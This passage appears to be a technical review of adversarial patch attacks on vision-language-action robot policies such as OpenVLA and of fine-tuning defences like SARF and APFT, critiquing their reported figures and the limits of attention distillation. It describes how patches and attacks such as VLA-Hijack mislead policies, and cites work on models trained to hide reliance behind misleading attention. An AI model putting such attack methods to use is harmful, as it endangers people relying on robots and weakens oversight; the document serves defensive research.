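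Consistency measures can also be used to warn of failure. STAC, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), adds up the disagreement between a policy's successive predictions and issues a warning when the total passes a threshold. The total grew faster in failed attempts than in successful ones. *ActProbe* (2026) includes a version for policies that output one action at a time, such as OpenVLA. It takes the squared change between successive actions and divides it by the number of action dimensions. This measure has the same weakness as APFT's temporal loss, because it is zero when an arm keeps making the same wrong movement or stands still.

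An independent reference can resolve that ambiguity. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, point out that an unchanging image may mean either a legitimate pause or a camera that has stopped updating. Their safeguard therefore compares the motion in the image with the robot's joint readings and its recent actions. When a semi-transparent pattern covered part of the image, the safeguard raised π0's success rate on LIBERO from 49.3 to 90.3 per cent. It first estimates the pattern $Q$ and its opacity $\alpha$, then recovers the hidden scene from the covered region $P$ as

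$$X=\frac{P-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

This works only if some of the scene shows through. For an opaque sheet of paper, $\alpha$ is 1, so the denominator is zero and the image contains nothing from behind the paper. The method also needs clean images from the start of the attempt, which it would not have if the patch were already on the table.

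## What the fine-tuning experiments measured

SARF and APFT both brought OpenVLA's failure rate under attack close to its rate with no patch in view. In the LIBERO simulator, the undefended policy failed on 23.2 per cent of attempts with no patch and on every attempt with a patch that the group had designed to capture attention. SARF reduced the average failure rate under attack over the four suites to 28.6 per cent, and APFT reduced it to 25.9 per cent. EDPA fine-tuning, the defence by Xu and colleagues that works on image features alone, reduced it only to 96.6 per cent.

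The group released both papers in August 2026, and Dongfu Yin and Jinquan Zhang worked on both. The papers share many baseline figures, so the APFT results extend the SARF study rather than test it independently.

### Failure rates in simulation

Yin and Zhang ran three rounds of 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks in a suite, or 1,500 attempts per suite. The standard error of a suite's failure rate is therefore about one percentage point. They do not say whether they also trained the defence three times. If they trained it only once, the published margins leave out any variation between training runs.

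The table shows average failure rates, in per cent, over the four suites. The figures for the undefended policy and for EDPA fine-tuning come from the SARF paper. The last row is for the group's own attack, which was AGSD in the SARF experiments and VASA in the APFT experiments.

| Patch | Undefended | EDPA fine-tuning | SARF | APFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Random | 49.5 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
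| UADA | 97.3 | 78.3 | 26.8 | 25.0 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| AGSD or VASA | 100.0 | 96.6 | 28.6 | 25.9 |

Under the strongest patch, SARF fails about 5 points more often than without a patch, and APFT fails between 2 and 3 points more often. Neither defence makes the policy noticeably worse on clean images.

The last row favours APFT because it was trained on VASA patches, and the EDPA row favours EDPA fine-tuning for the same reason. UADA and UPA are fairer tests because neither defence was trained on them. APFT failed on about 25 per cent of attempts under each, while EDPA fine-tuning failed on 78 per cent under UADA and 61 per cent under UPA. Neither UADA nor UPA has an objective that targets attention, so APFT's protection extends beyond attacks designed to capture attention.

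SARF's advantage over EDPA fine-tuning is smaller in a later paper from the same group, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gives new figures for EDPA fine-tuning on the Goal and Long suites. Under EDPA patches, the fine-tuned policy fails on 39.6 per cent of attempts on Goal and 72.4 per cent on Long, compared with 73.9 and 91.2 per cent in the SARF paper. This reduces SARF's lead from 48.5 to 14.2 points on Goal and from 37.2 to 18.4 points on Long. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not comment on the change. Their figures for EDPA fine-tuning on clean images and under AGSD are unchanged, so this baseline still fails almost always under AGSD. Nobody has remeasured its failure rates under UADA and UPA, which might also fall.

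### Removing one loss at a time

The group retrained OpenVLA with some of the losses left out to see which ones matter. The table compares the two papers' failure rates, in per cent. The SARF figures are for the Spatial suite alone, whereas Yin and Zhang label theirs as results for all of LIBERO. "Attacked" means AGSD for SARF and VASA for APFT.

| Losses in training | SARF, clean | SARF, attacked | APFT, clean | APFT, attacked |
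|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.4 | 17.0 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| All except attention distillation | 14.2 | 87.5 | 23.8 | 87.5 |
| All except feature anchoring | 31.6 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 44.4 |
| All except geometric consistency | 14.0 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 38.8 |
| Attention distillation only | 34.7 | 54.4 | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| Geometric consistency only | 37.9 | 81.6 | 27.9 | 81.6 |

Removing attention distillation weakens SARF under attack far more than removing any other component. The result also helps in comparing SARF with EDPA fine-tuning, which used different training patches. Without attention distillation, SARF is a feature-based defence that still has its own training patches, and it fails on 87.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 90.2 per cent for EDPA fine-tuning in the same suite. Different training patches are therefore unlikely to explain SARF's advantage under AGSD.

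With a random pattern in view, however, this version of SARF failed on 44.6 per cent of attempts on Spatial, compared with 35.8 per cent for the undefended policy. EDPA fine-tuning, which has a similar feature loss, lowered the rate to 19.4 per cent. Something may therefore have gone wrong in the SARF run, in which case the 87.5 per cent would exaggerate the importance of attention distillation.

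Attention distillation is not enough by itself. A student trained with this loss alone fails on 54.4 per cent of attempts under attack and on 34.7 per cent with no patch, more than twice the undefended policy's 14.2. Neither paper reports how closely this student's attention matched the teacher's. The student may have learned the right attention but still received poor content from the image tokens, or it may also have learned the attention poorly.

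Subtracting the clean failure rate from the attacked one roughly measures the damage the patch itself does. For SARF, the difference is 2.6 points with all losses, 5.6 without feature anchoring and 21.8 without geometric consistency. Feature anchoring seems mainly to keep the policy competent, and geometric consistency mainly to protect it from the patch. Clean failures did not rise without geometric consistency, although the SARF paper credits both losses with preserving clean performance.

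The losses also work better together than their separate effects would suggest. On Spatial, where the failure rate starts at 100 per cent, attention distillation alone lowers it by 45.6 points, and the two feature losses together lower it by 12.5. Using all three lowers it by 83.0 points, about 25 more than the sum of those reductions. The group did not publish a result for feature anchoring alone, so there is no direct comparison between preserving only attention and preserving only features.

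Attention distillation may also do more than undo attention capture. With random patterns, leaving out distillation raised SARF's failure rate on Spatial from 15.0 to 44.6 per cent. Yet Yin and Zhang report that attention stays on the relevant regions under a random pattern, so there should have been little capture to undo. The attention loss may give the encoder additional training on the features that matter for action, or the averaged heatmaps may hide smaller shifts in attention. But 44.6 is also the odd result described earlier, so that run would need to be repeated to check whether the increase is real.

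### Figures that match and figures that moved

Some of the ablation results are the same in both papers, although they supposedly describe different tests. Each paper gives 15 failure rates for the five reduced sets of losses, including the rates for random patterns, and eight of the 15 are identical in the two papers. The margins of error are identical in all 15 cases and in the three for the full methods.

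An average over four suites would not normally equal the result for Spatial alone, because OpenVLA fails much more often on Long. Of the two versions without attention distillation, only APFT's includes the temporal loss, yet both fail on exactly 87.5 per cent of attempts. The simplest explanation is that Yin and Zhang reused part of the earlier table, but they do not say so.

Both papers report a clean failure rate of 31.6 per cent without feature anchoring. That is 17 points worse than the full method if the figure is for Spatial, but only 8 points worse if it is for LIBERO as a whole, so the label affects how much anchoring appears to help. The repeated margins also cast doubt on any significance test for APFT's ablations, including the test of the small gain from the temporal loss.

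A separate problem is that the papers report different failure rates for EDPA fine-tuning. The table gives these rates, in per cent, for the two suites where the papers differ most.

| Patch | Object, SARF paper | Object, APFT paper | Long, SARF paper | Long, APFT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 58.8 | 43.9 | 97.4 | 86.7 |
| UPA | 43.9 | 58.6 | 86.7 | 51.5 |
| EDPA | 58.6 | 99.8 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
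| AGSD or VASA | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

On Object, the APFT paper's figure for each of the first three attacks is the SARF paper's figure for the next attack down. The same is true of the UADA figure on Long. The figures for UPA and EDPA on Long, 51.5 and 54.0, match the results for the policy defended by SARF, including the margins. This looks like a mistake in assembling the table. It makes the rival defence look much better on Long but, under EDPA, much worse on Object, so it doesn't consistently favour APFT. It barely affects the comparison under the group's own attack.

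The SARF paper's version is the more reliable of the two because its averages match the original source. For the five conditions that both papers include, all 20 of its average failure rates for EDPA fine-tuning equal those of Xu and colleagues to the last decimal, but 19 of the 20 margins of error differ. If the group had copied the results, the margins should match too, and if it had rerun the experiments, the averages would be unlikely to all match. It is unclear where the margins come from.

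Neither of the later publications resolves these discrepancies. Yin and Zhang's abstract, on their journal's page of forthcoming papers, gives the same headline results, 25.9 per cent in simulation and 67.4 per cent on the robot. For SARF on Goal and Long, the figures from Zhang, Yang and colleagues match the original ones in five of six cases. The exception is the failure rate under AGSD on Goal, which they report as 27.0 per cent and the SARF paper reports as 26.5. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe 500 attempts per suite, and such close agreement over that many attempts suggests that most of the figures come from the same runs.

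### Results on the PiPER arm

The group also tested both defences on the PiPER arm with a printed patch in view. Each combination of task and condition had 100 trials, for a total of 2,000 for APFT across five tasks and four conditions. The group varied the object positions and camera viewpoint between trials and ran the trials in random order. The table gives success rates, as both papers do for the physical tests.

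| Experiment and task | No patch, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, EDPA fine-tuning | Patch, SARF or APFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF: pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
| SARF: open drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
| SARF: stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| **SARF: average** | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 |
| APFT: pick and place | 79 | 28 | 50 | 76 |
| APFT: open drawer | 75 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| APFT: sort cube | 70 | 24 | 43 | 66 |
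| APFT: pour liquid | 68 | 24 | 36 | 64 |
| APFT: stack cube | 66 | 14 | 29 | 61 |
| **APFT: average** | 71.6 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 67.4 |

A success rate measured in 100 trials is not very precise. If the true rate is $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 4.8 percentage points for a rate of 65 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for a single task then extends about 9 points either way. Averaging reduces this to about 5 points for SARF's three tasks and 4 points for APFT's five. These figures cover only the luck of the trials, and would not reveal a difference between one trained copy of the defence and another.

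The gains over the undefended policy are far too large to be due to chance, and so is SARF's 24-point lead over EDPA fine-tuning. It is less certain how far SARF and APFT fall short of the undefended policy's average without a patch. SARF's average of 65.0 per cent is 7.0 points lower, with a standard error of about 3.8 points for the difference. APFT's is 4.2 points lower, with a standard error of about 2.9. Recovery could therefore be nearly complete, but there could also be a real loss of 10 points for APFT or 14 for SARF.

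The trials also do not show that APFT is better than SARF on the arm. Their overall averages are not directly comparable because they cover different tasks. On the three tasks included in both experiments, APFT averaged 69.0 per cent and SARF 65.0 per cent, and this gap could easily be due to chance.

The two papers may also share some of these trials. For stacking, their success rates are identical in all three conditions without SARF or APFT. If the trials were separate and the true rates were equal to the measured ones, the chance of three exact matches would be about 3 in 10,000. Most of their figures for the other two shared tasks differ.

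The physical experiments leave out two useful controls. The group did not publish a success rate for a defended policy with no patch in view, so the defence's effect on normal performance on a real table is unknown. It also did not publish one for a random printed pattern. Some of the drop from 72 to 23 per cent could come from having any sheet of paper in the scene, but the published trials don't measure how much.

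It is also unclear which images the policy received. Yin and Zhang say it received images from both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, but they attribute some of the remaining failures to the limits of a single view. The original OpenVLA takes one image per step. They also report that the defended policy still failed when the arm completely hid the target object. Retraining the encoder cannot fix this if the object isn't visible in any image.

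### Patches that nobody optimised

Random patterns roughly double OpenVLA's failure rate in the experiments by this group and by Xu and colleagues, so about a third of the extra failures that AGSD causes also occur with a random pattern. SARF, APFT and EDPA fine-tuning remove almost all of these extra failures that occur with random patterns, so a good explanation of the defences has to account for them too.

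Other groups found smaller effects. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which presents an attack with natural-looking patches, reports that OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO was 23.5 per cent without a patch and 39.5 per cent with an unoptimised control patch. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the RECLAIM defence, found almost no effect from either a plain grey square or a patch made by shuffling the pixels of an adversarial one. The table shows the undefended policy's failure rates in per cent.

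| Experiment | No patch | Unoptimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, random noise | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| SARF and APFT, random pattern | 23.2 | 49.5 |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, unoptimised patch | 23.5 | 39.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, shuffled pixels | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, grey square | 31.3 | 32.1 |

Zhu and colleagues ran only 80 attempts without a patch and 240 with each control. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so they could have missed a small effect, but they are very unlikely to have missed one of more than 20 points.

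The most likely reason for the disagreement is where the patches were placed. Zhu and colleagues used patches of the usual size but put them only on background regions, which they chose from the first image of each attempt. Xu and colleagues' definition allows a patch anywhere in the image, including over an important object. If covering objects causes the failures, background patches should be nearly harmless, as Zhu and colleagues found.

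This is puzzling, because retraining an encoder should not make a hidden object visible. Suppose the patch raised the failure rate from 23.2 to 49.5 per cent only by hiding something essential, and that the robot always failed when this happened. The patch would then have to hide something essential in about 34 per cent of attempts.

Complete covering is much rarer than that. A randomly placed square patch that fills a twentieth of the image will cover all of a square object three fifths as wide as the patch only about 1 per cent of the time. But it will overlap the object about 21 per cent of the time. With two such objects, such as a bowl and a plate, it could overlap at least one of them up to 42 per cent of the time. If most of these partial overlaps made the undefended policy fail, they could explain the doubling.

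Encoder training can handle a partly covered object, because the feature losses reward the encoder for giving covered squares their clean features. When half of a bowl is visible, the encoder has a good deal of information about the other half. It may even handle a completely hidden object in LIBERO, where each task starts from similar layouts and the encoder can learn where the bowl usually stands. That would not work if the bowl could be anywhere on the table.

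Alternatively, random noise might disturb the features of neighbouring squares that remain visible, and training could correct this too. The shuffled patch of Zhu and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, since it is also a jumble of pixels and did no measurable harm when placed on the background. But its colours differ from those of random noise, and the disturbance might matter only close to an object.

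Sorting the attempts in the existing experiments by what the patch covered could settle the question. If occlusion is responsible, the undefended policy's extra failures should occur mostly when the patch overlaps the gripper or an object, and the defended policy should recover best when part of the object is still visible. Sorting the attempts would also separate resistance to an attacker from ordinary tolerance of clutter, two effects that the averages for SARF and APFT combine.

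### Code, replication and other policies

No independent group is known to have repeated the SARF or APFT experiments, and neither method has any known public code. Xu and colleagues have released the code for EDPA and its defence, so other researchers can check that baseline.

Research by other groups has mostly produced new defences. Zhu and colleagues compared their defence with methods that find and remove a patch from the image, but not with SARF or APFT. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector combined with a response to the attacks it detects. It reports that with this defence, OpenVLA failed on about 38 per cent of attempts under VLA-Hijack and 37 per cent under UPA-RFAS, compared with 98 and 100 per cent without it. There are no published results for SARF or APFT against these two attacks,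 so these figures cannot be compared with theirs. VLA-Hijack would be a particularly useful test, because it misleads the policy about the position of its own arm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues provide the main new evidence on whether SARF works outside the suite it trained on. For each suite $i$ they subtract the original encoder's weights from the defended encoder's, which gives the update $\Delta_i$ that the defence made. They average the updates from Spatial and Object to get $\bar\Delta$, and add a rescaled version to the encoders of the policies for Goal and Long:

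$$\Delta=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\Delta_1\|+\|\Delta_2\|\right)}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta$$

The formula rescales the average because averaging shortens updates that point in different directions. For example, two perpendicular updates of length 1 have an average of length 0.71, which the formula restores to 1.

With this transferred update, OpenVLA failed under AGSD on 28.2 per cent of attempts on Goal and 56.8 per cent on Long. Training with SARF directly on those suites gave failure rates of 27.0 and 56.8 per cent. Without the rescaling, the failure rates were 47.6 and 68.8 per cent. The near-complete transfer suggests that SARF does not depend mainly on memorising the layouts of one suite, although all four suites share the same simulator and style of scene. Updates from EDPA fine-tuning also transferred, but they gave almost no protection against AGSD, and EDPA fine-tuning itself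 gives almost none either.

The same paper includes tests on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, but only with EDPA fine-tuning. On OpenVLA-OFT, direct fine-tuning reduced the failure rate under EDPA patches on both cameras from 77.8 to 3.8 per cent on Goal and from 90.0 to 14.8 per cent on Long. On π0, the rate fell from 50.4 to 10.6 per cent on Goal and from 67.2 to 27.4 per cent on Long. A loss on image features alone can therefore substantially reduce failures under EDPA in policies that start out more robust than OpenVLA.

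It is unknown whether attention distillation would add much on these policies. Its clearest advantage on OpenVLA was against AGSD, and the tests on the other two did not include that attack. The SARF team lists other policies, natural clutter and attacks by third parties as future work. Yin and Zhang say they limited the full set of defence tests to OpenVLA to keep the computation manageable and because VASA damaged that policy most.

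## Why the same attention map does not guarantee the same action

An attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a patch can change it through the weights, the values or both. Attention distillation compares only the weights, so a student can match the teacher's map exactly and still pass on different information.

### Errors in the weights and errors in the values

Consider one attention head and one position that produces an action. Let $P^T_j$ and $P^S_j$ be the weights that the teacher and the student give to token $j$, and let $v^T_j$ and $v^S_j$ be the token's value vectors in the two copies. The difference between the two attention outputs is then

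$$o^S-o^T=\sum_j (P^S_j-P^T_j)\,v^S_j+\sum_j P^T_j\,(v^S_j-v^T_j)$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed weights. The second is the effect of the changed values while the weights stay at the teacher's level. (Multiplying out confirms the formula, because the terms $P^T_jv^S_j$ cancel.) The triangle inequality then limits the size of the gap:

$$\|o^S-o^T\|\le\|P^S-P^T\|_1\,\max_j\|v^S_j\|+\sum_j P^T_j\,\|v^S_j-v^T_j\|$$

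The L1 distance $\|P^S-P^T\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences in weight, and it is twice the share of attention that has moved. Attention distillation controls it through the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in nats:

$$\|P^S-P^T\|_1\le\sqrt{8\,D_{\text{JS}}}$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least half their squared L1 distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Each distribution is half as far from the midpoint as from the other distribution, so each divergence, and therefore the average, is at least an eighth of the squared distance between them. For the captured head in the earlier four-token example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.42 gives an upper bound of 1.83 on the L1 distance, and the actual distance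 is 1.69.

The guarantee depends on the square root of the loss, so it improves slowly as training reduces the loss. A divergence of 0.01 still allows up to 14 per cent of a head's attention to be in the wrong place. The loss is also an average over heads. If 31 heads match perfectly and one has three quarters of its attention in the wrong place, the average is only about 0.01.

The sums cover every token the position attends to, including the prompt. A loss on attention maps rescaled to the image alone therefore limits only part of the first sum. Even a perfect match across all tokens removes the first sum but not the second.

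### Equal maps with different outputs, and the reverse

The four-token example shows how much the second sum can matter. The weights on the clean image are 0.44 for the gripper, 0.44 for the target object, and 0.06 each for the background and the patch location. Suppose the gripper's value vector is (1, 0), the target's is (0, 1) and the other two are zero. The output is then (0.44, 0.44). If the patch reverses the target's value vector to (0, −1) without changing any weight, the output becomes (0.44, −0.44). If the second number determines in later layers whether the arm moves left or right, the arm moves the wrong way.

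The table adds two cases. In the second row, only the value at the patch location changes, to (0, −20). The third row uses a separate example with three tokens, whose values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The teacher divides its attention equally between the first two tokens, and the student gives all its attention to the third.

| Case | Attention loss (nats) | Teacher's output | Student's output |
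|---|---|---|---|
| Target's value reversed | 0 | (0.44, 0.44) | (0.44, −0.44) |
| Very long value at the patch | 0 | (0.44, 0.44) | (0.44, −0.76) |
| All attention on other tokens | 0.69 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the second row, a patch with 6 per cent of the attention outweighs the target with 44 per cent. Such an extreme value may be hard to produce in OpenVLA, because Llama 2 rescales each token before computing its value vector. The patch's token would have to point in a direction that the value computation stretches much more than other directions.

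If the student gave the patch no weight, the patch's value would not matter. Attention distillation does not train the student to do this, because the teacher usually gives some weight to the empty table at that location. The defence in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* does set the weight close to zero, in every attention layer of the image encoders. It lowers the attention scores of suspicious squares before the softmax, so that other squares take in almost nothing from them. It finds these squares by using gradients to trace which parts of the image contribute most to a mismatch between the camera image and the robot's sense of its own position. The real arm also scores highly, so the method excludes the region where the arm should be.

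The third row shows the opposite problem, because the outputs are identical even though the two maps have no token in common and the loss is at its maximum. (A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but it can come as close as needed.) In each OpenVLA head, many changes to the image weights leave the output unchanged. A head has 256 image weights, one per image token, and its value vectors contain 128 numbers (4,096 divided among 32 heads). A change that preserves the output must therefore satisfy 128 equations, plus one that keeps the sum of the weights constant. This leaves at least 127 independent directions in which the weights can change.

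*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2020) describes how different attention weights can give the same output when there are more tokens than numbers in a head's value vectors. A real network's attention weights can't vary this freely, because keys and values come from the same tokens. Still, attention distillation may correct some harmless changes, and its loss misses some harmful ones.

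Later layers can also shrink or magnify the gap in one head's output before OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each number in the action. If the best bin leads all others by 2 points, changing each score by less than 1 point can't alter the choice, but if the lead is only 0.02, a tiny change can. Switching to a neighbouring bin hardly matters, but switching to one at the other end of the range can ruin a grasp.

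### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different attention weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both premises mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word before an attention layer combines the results.

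To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on how much the prediction changed when they left out a word. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, τ for gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that recurrent networks blend the words, so the weight at one word's position also reflects other words.

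*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) raises the same concern about transformers, whose internal vectors combine information from many inputs. The concern also applies to heatmaps of robot policies. Yin and Zhang drew theirs from the final layers of the language model, where each image token may already contain information from other squares. A heatmap that highlights a cup therefore does not prove that the policy is using information about the cup, although Yin and Zhang write that their heatmaps directly link the attention losses to the gains in robustness.

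To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for the most different weights that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01, and for many texts they found weights close to the maximum possible distance of 0.69 nats from the originals. The main exception was medical notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the answer and shifting attention away from them changes the prediction.

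Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on the first premise but made two objections to the second experiment. First, Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, finding another explanation does not make the first one false. In a film review of 179 words, many sets of weights will inevitably lead to the same yes-or-no answer.

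Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On four datasets, the new models' attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 nats, but their predictions differed by only 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points, and they classified about as well. Real models can thus behave nearly the same while attending very differently, although the effect was much smaller than Jain and Wallace's experiment had suggested.

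In the same experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models only to match the predictions, with no incentive to attend differently, and the attention ended up within 0.04 to 0.10 nats of the original. Training models to match outputs therefore made their attention largely match too. A robot policy trained to match the teacher's actions might also end up with attention close to the teacher's.

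Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a text classifier's largest attention weight to zero and checked whether its decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight did not change the decision in the vast majority of cases. Gradients often predicted the effect of removing weights better than the weights' sizes did. Serrano and Smith still found the comparison between largest and random weights mildly encouraging, and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

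Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that training can make attention misleading. They penalised models for attending to certain words, such as those that reveal a person's gender. The models learned to give these words very little attention but still relied on them, with little loss of accuracy. Attention distillation also trains directly on the map, so a student could learn to give the patch little attention while information from the patch still reaches the action through other tokens.

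Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the goal in the main papers is to find which inputs were responsible for a prediction, and recommends methods designed to measure that, such as gradients. The role of attention also depends on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports evidence that attention weights are essential to a model's reasoning in tasks that compare two sequences, but matter little in some others. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still describes the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

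### Explaining an output and changing behaviour

The robot defences depend only on the claim that training the student to attend as the teacher does improves its actions when a patch is in view. This can be true even if attention is a poor explanation of those actions, and the debate over attention as explanation includes some evidence for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processed each word separately and combined the results using weights they imposed. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, for four sources of weights. The datasets are medical notes on diabetes and anaemia, and two collections of film-review text, SST and IMDb.

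| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the original model's weights than with any it learned for itself, so imposing good attention can improve behaviour. But the result also depends on the values, as the bottom row shows. On IMDb, the model trained to attend differently had an F1 score of 0.905 with its own unusual weights. The small network scored 0.700 with the same weights, because the content it computed for each word differed from the representations that had developed alongside those weights.

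The small network learned its task with the imposed weights in place, whereas the language model in SARF and APFT is frozen. Freezing the model may help the defence, because it already works well with the teacher's attention, as long as the image tokens still contain the information it relies on.

In robot policies, changes in attention only partly predict changes in action. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered irrelevant parts of the images in 1,000 episodes and measured how much π0.5's attention maps and actions changed. For three kinds of alteration, the two changes had correlations of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56. Changes in the attention map therefore account for about a quarter to two fifths of the variation in how much the actions changed.

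Their own measure of importance blurs random parts of the image and records how much the action changes. Its correlations were 0.64 to 0.78, but it has a built-in advantage because they compute it from the policy's actions. A correlation also can't show whether correcting the attention would correct the action. Testing that requires an intervention, such as the attention knockouts other researchers have performed on robot policies.

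### Tokens that receive attention and contribute little

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when none of the tokens contain useful information. Many heads therefore place most of their attention on a token with a very short value vector, called an attention sink. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output. A target object with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.3, more than three times as much, although it looks faint on the heatmap.

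In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the attention weight alone. They found that separator tokens in the language model BERT received much attention but contributed little, because their vectors were short. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues found that many language models give strong attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean.

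*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that large image encoders, including DINOv2, use a few tokens in plain background areas to store information about the whole image. These tokens keep little information about their own squares of the image. Adding spare tokens, called registers, gives the encoder somewhere else to store the information and makes the attention maps cleaner. Unlike a typical sink, a storage token can contribute a great deal, but attention to it reveals little about what is at that place in the image.

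*See What You Are Told* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models have attention sinks, image tokens that consistently receive high attention despite being unrelated to the question. Removing those tokens hardly affected performance, but redirecting their surplus attention to other parts of the image improved it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that several groups have found that robot policies attend mostly to the background, and similar sinks may be one reason.

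However, some background squares did influence π0.5's actions, particularly in tasks where the policy often failed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used their blurring method to find the squares that most affected its actions, and calculated what share of them lay in irrelevant areas. Across 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, at the best of the five cut-offs they tried. This harmful reliance and a harmless sink both appear as bright spots on the background of an attention map, so the map can't be used to tell them apart.

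Attention distillation also copies the teacher's attention sinks, which has mixed effects. Suppose the teacher's head gives 0.9 of its attention to the sink and 0.1 to the target object. The value vectors have the same lengths as in the example above, and the patch's value vector also has length 3. The table compares three errors a student could make.

| Error in the student | Attention loss (nats) | Change in the output |
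|---|---|---|
| 0.1 moves from the target to the patch | 0.07 | up to 0.6 |
| 0.9 moves from the sink to another sink | 0.62 | at most 0.18 |
| 0.9 moves from the sink to the patch | 0.62 | about 2.7 |

The first error replaces all the useful information but adds only 0.07 to the loss, while the second is nearly harmless but adds nine times as much. In heads like this one, much of the training may therefore go toward reducing differences that hardly affect the robot.

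The third error shows why copying sinks can still be valuable. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds almost nothing to the computation. If a patch draws that attention away, the head starts adding strong, irrelevant content. Keeping its attention on the sink prevents this, as long as the sink's value vector remains short. This works only if the loss covers the sink, and a loss on the image tokens alone would miss a sink in the prompt.

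### With the features anchored as well

The best reply to these counterexamples is that SARF and APFT combine attention distillation with feature anchoring. Feature anchoring limits changes in the value vectors, so training reduces both parts of the gap.

The first layer of the language model allows a precise version of this argument, if feature anchoring compares the tokens after the projector. Let $r$ be the length to which Llama 2 rescales every token. If $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's token $j$, the rescaled tokens are $r\sqrt{2(1-c_j)}$ apart. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which the value computation can stretch a vector. Then

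$$\sum_j P^T_j\,\|v^S_j-v^T_j\|\le\sigma r\sum_j P^T_j\sqrt{2(1-c_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the image tokens. (The prompt's value vectors in this layer are the same in both copies.) If every cosine is 1, the values match exactly, and the free length of the tokens does no harm in this layer. If every cosine is 0.99, the right-hand side is still 14 per cent of $\sigma r$, the greatest length that a value vector can have. Here too, a small loss leaves a larger error than it seems to.

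This limit weights each token by the teacher's attention, but the anchoring loss counts all tokens equally. A student could completely reverse the token for the target object and add only 2/256, or about 0.008, to the anchoring loss. Yet the output could change drastically if that token receives 44 per cent of the teacher's attention.

Geometric consistency can detect this error because reversing one token also reverses its similarity to all the others. Feature anchoring detects the rotations that geometric consistency misses. When one of the three losses misses an error, another can therefore often detect it. The ablations are consistent with this explanation but do not prove that the losses worked this way.

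Attention distillation may also constrain the values indirectly. From the second layer on, an action position computes its query partly from the output of earlier attention layers. If that output is corrupted, the later queries will usually change, and so will the later attention maps. A loss on all 32 layers would compare 7,168 weights for each image token, more than the 4,096 numbers in the token, although many of these comparisons may be redundant. By the same reasoning, a loss on only a few layers would constrain the values much less.

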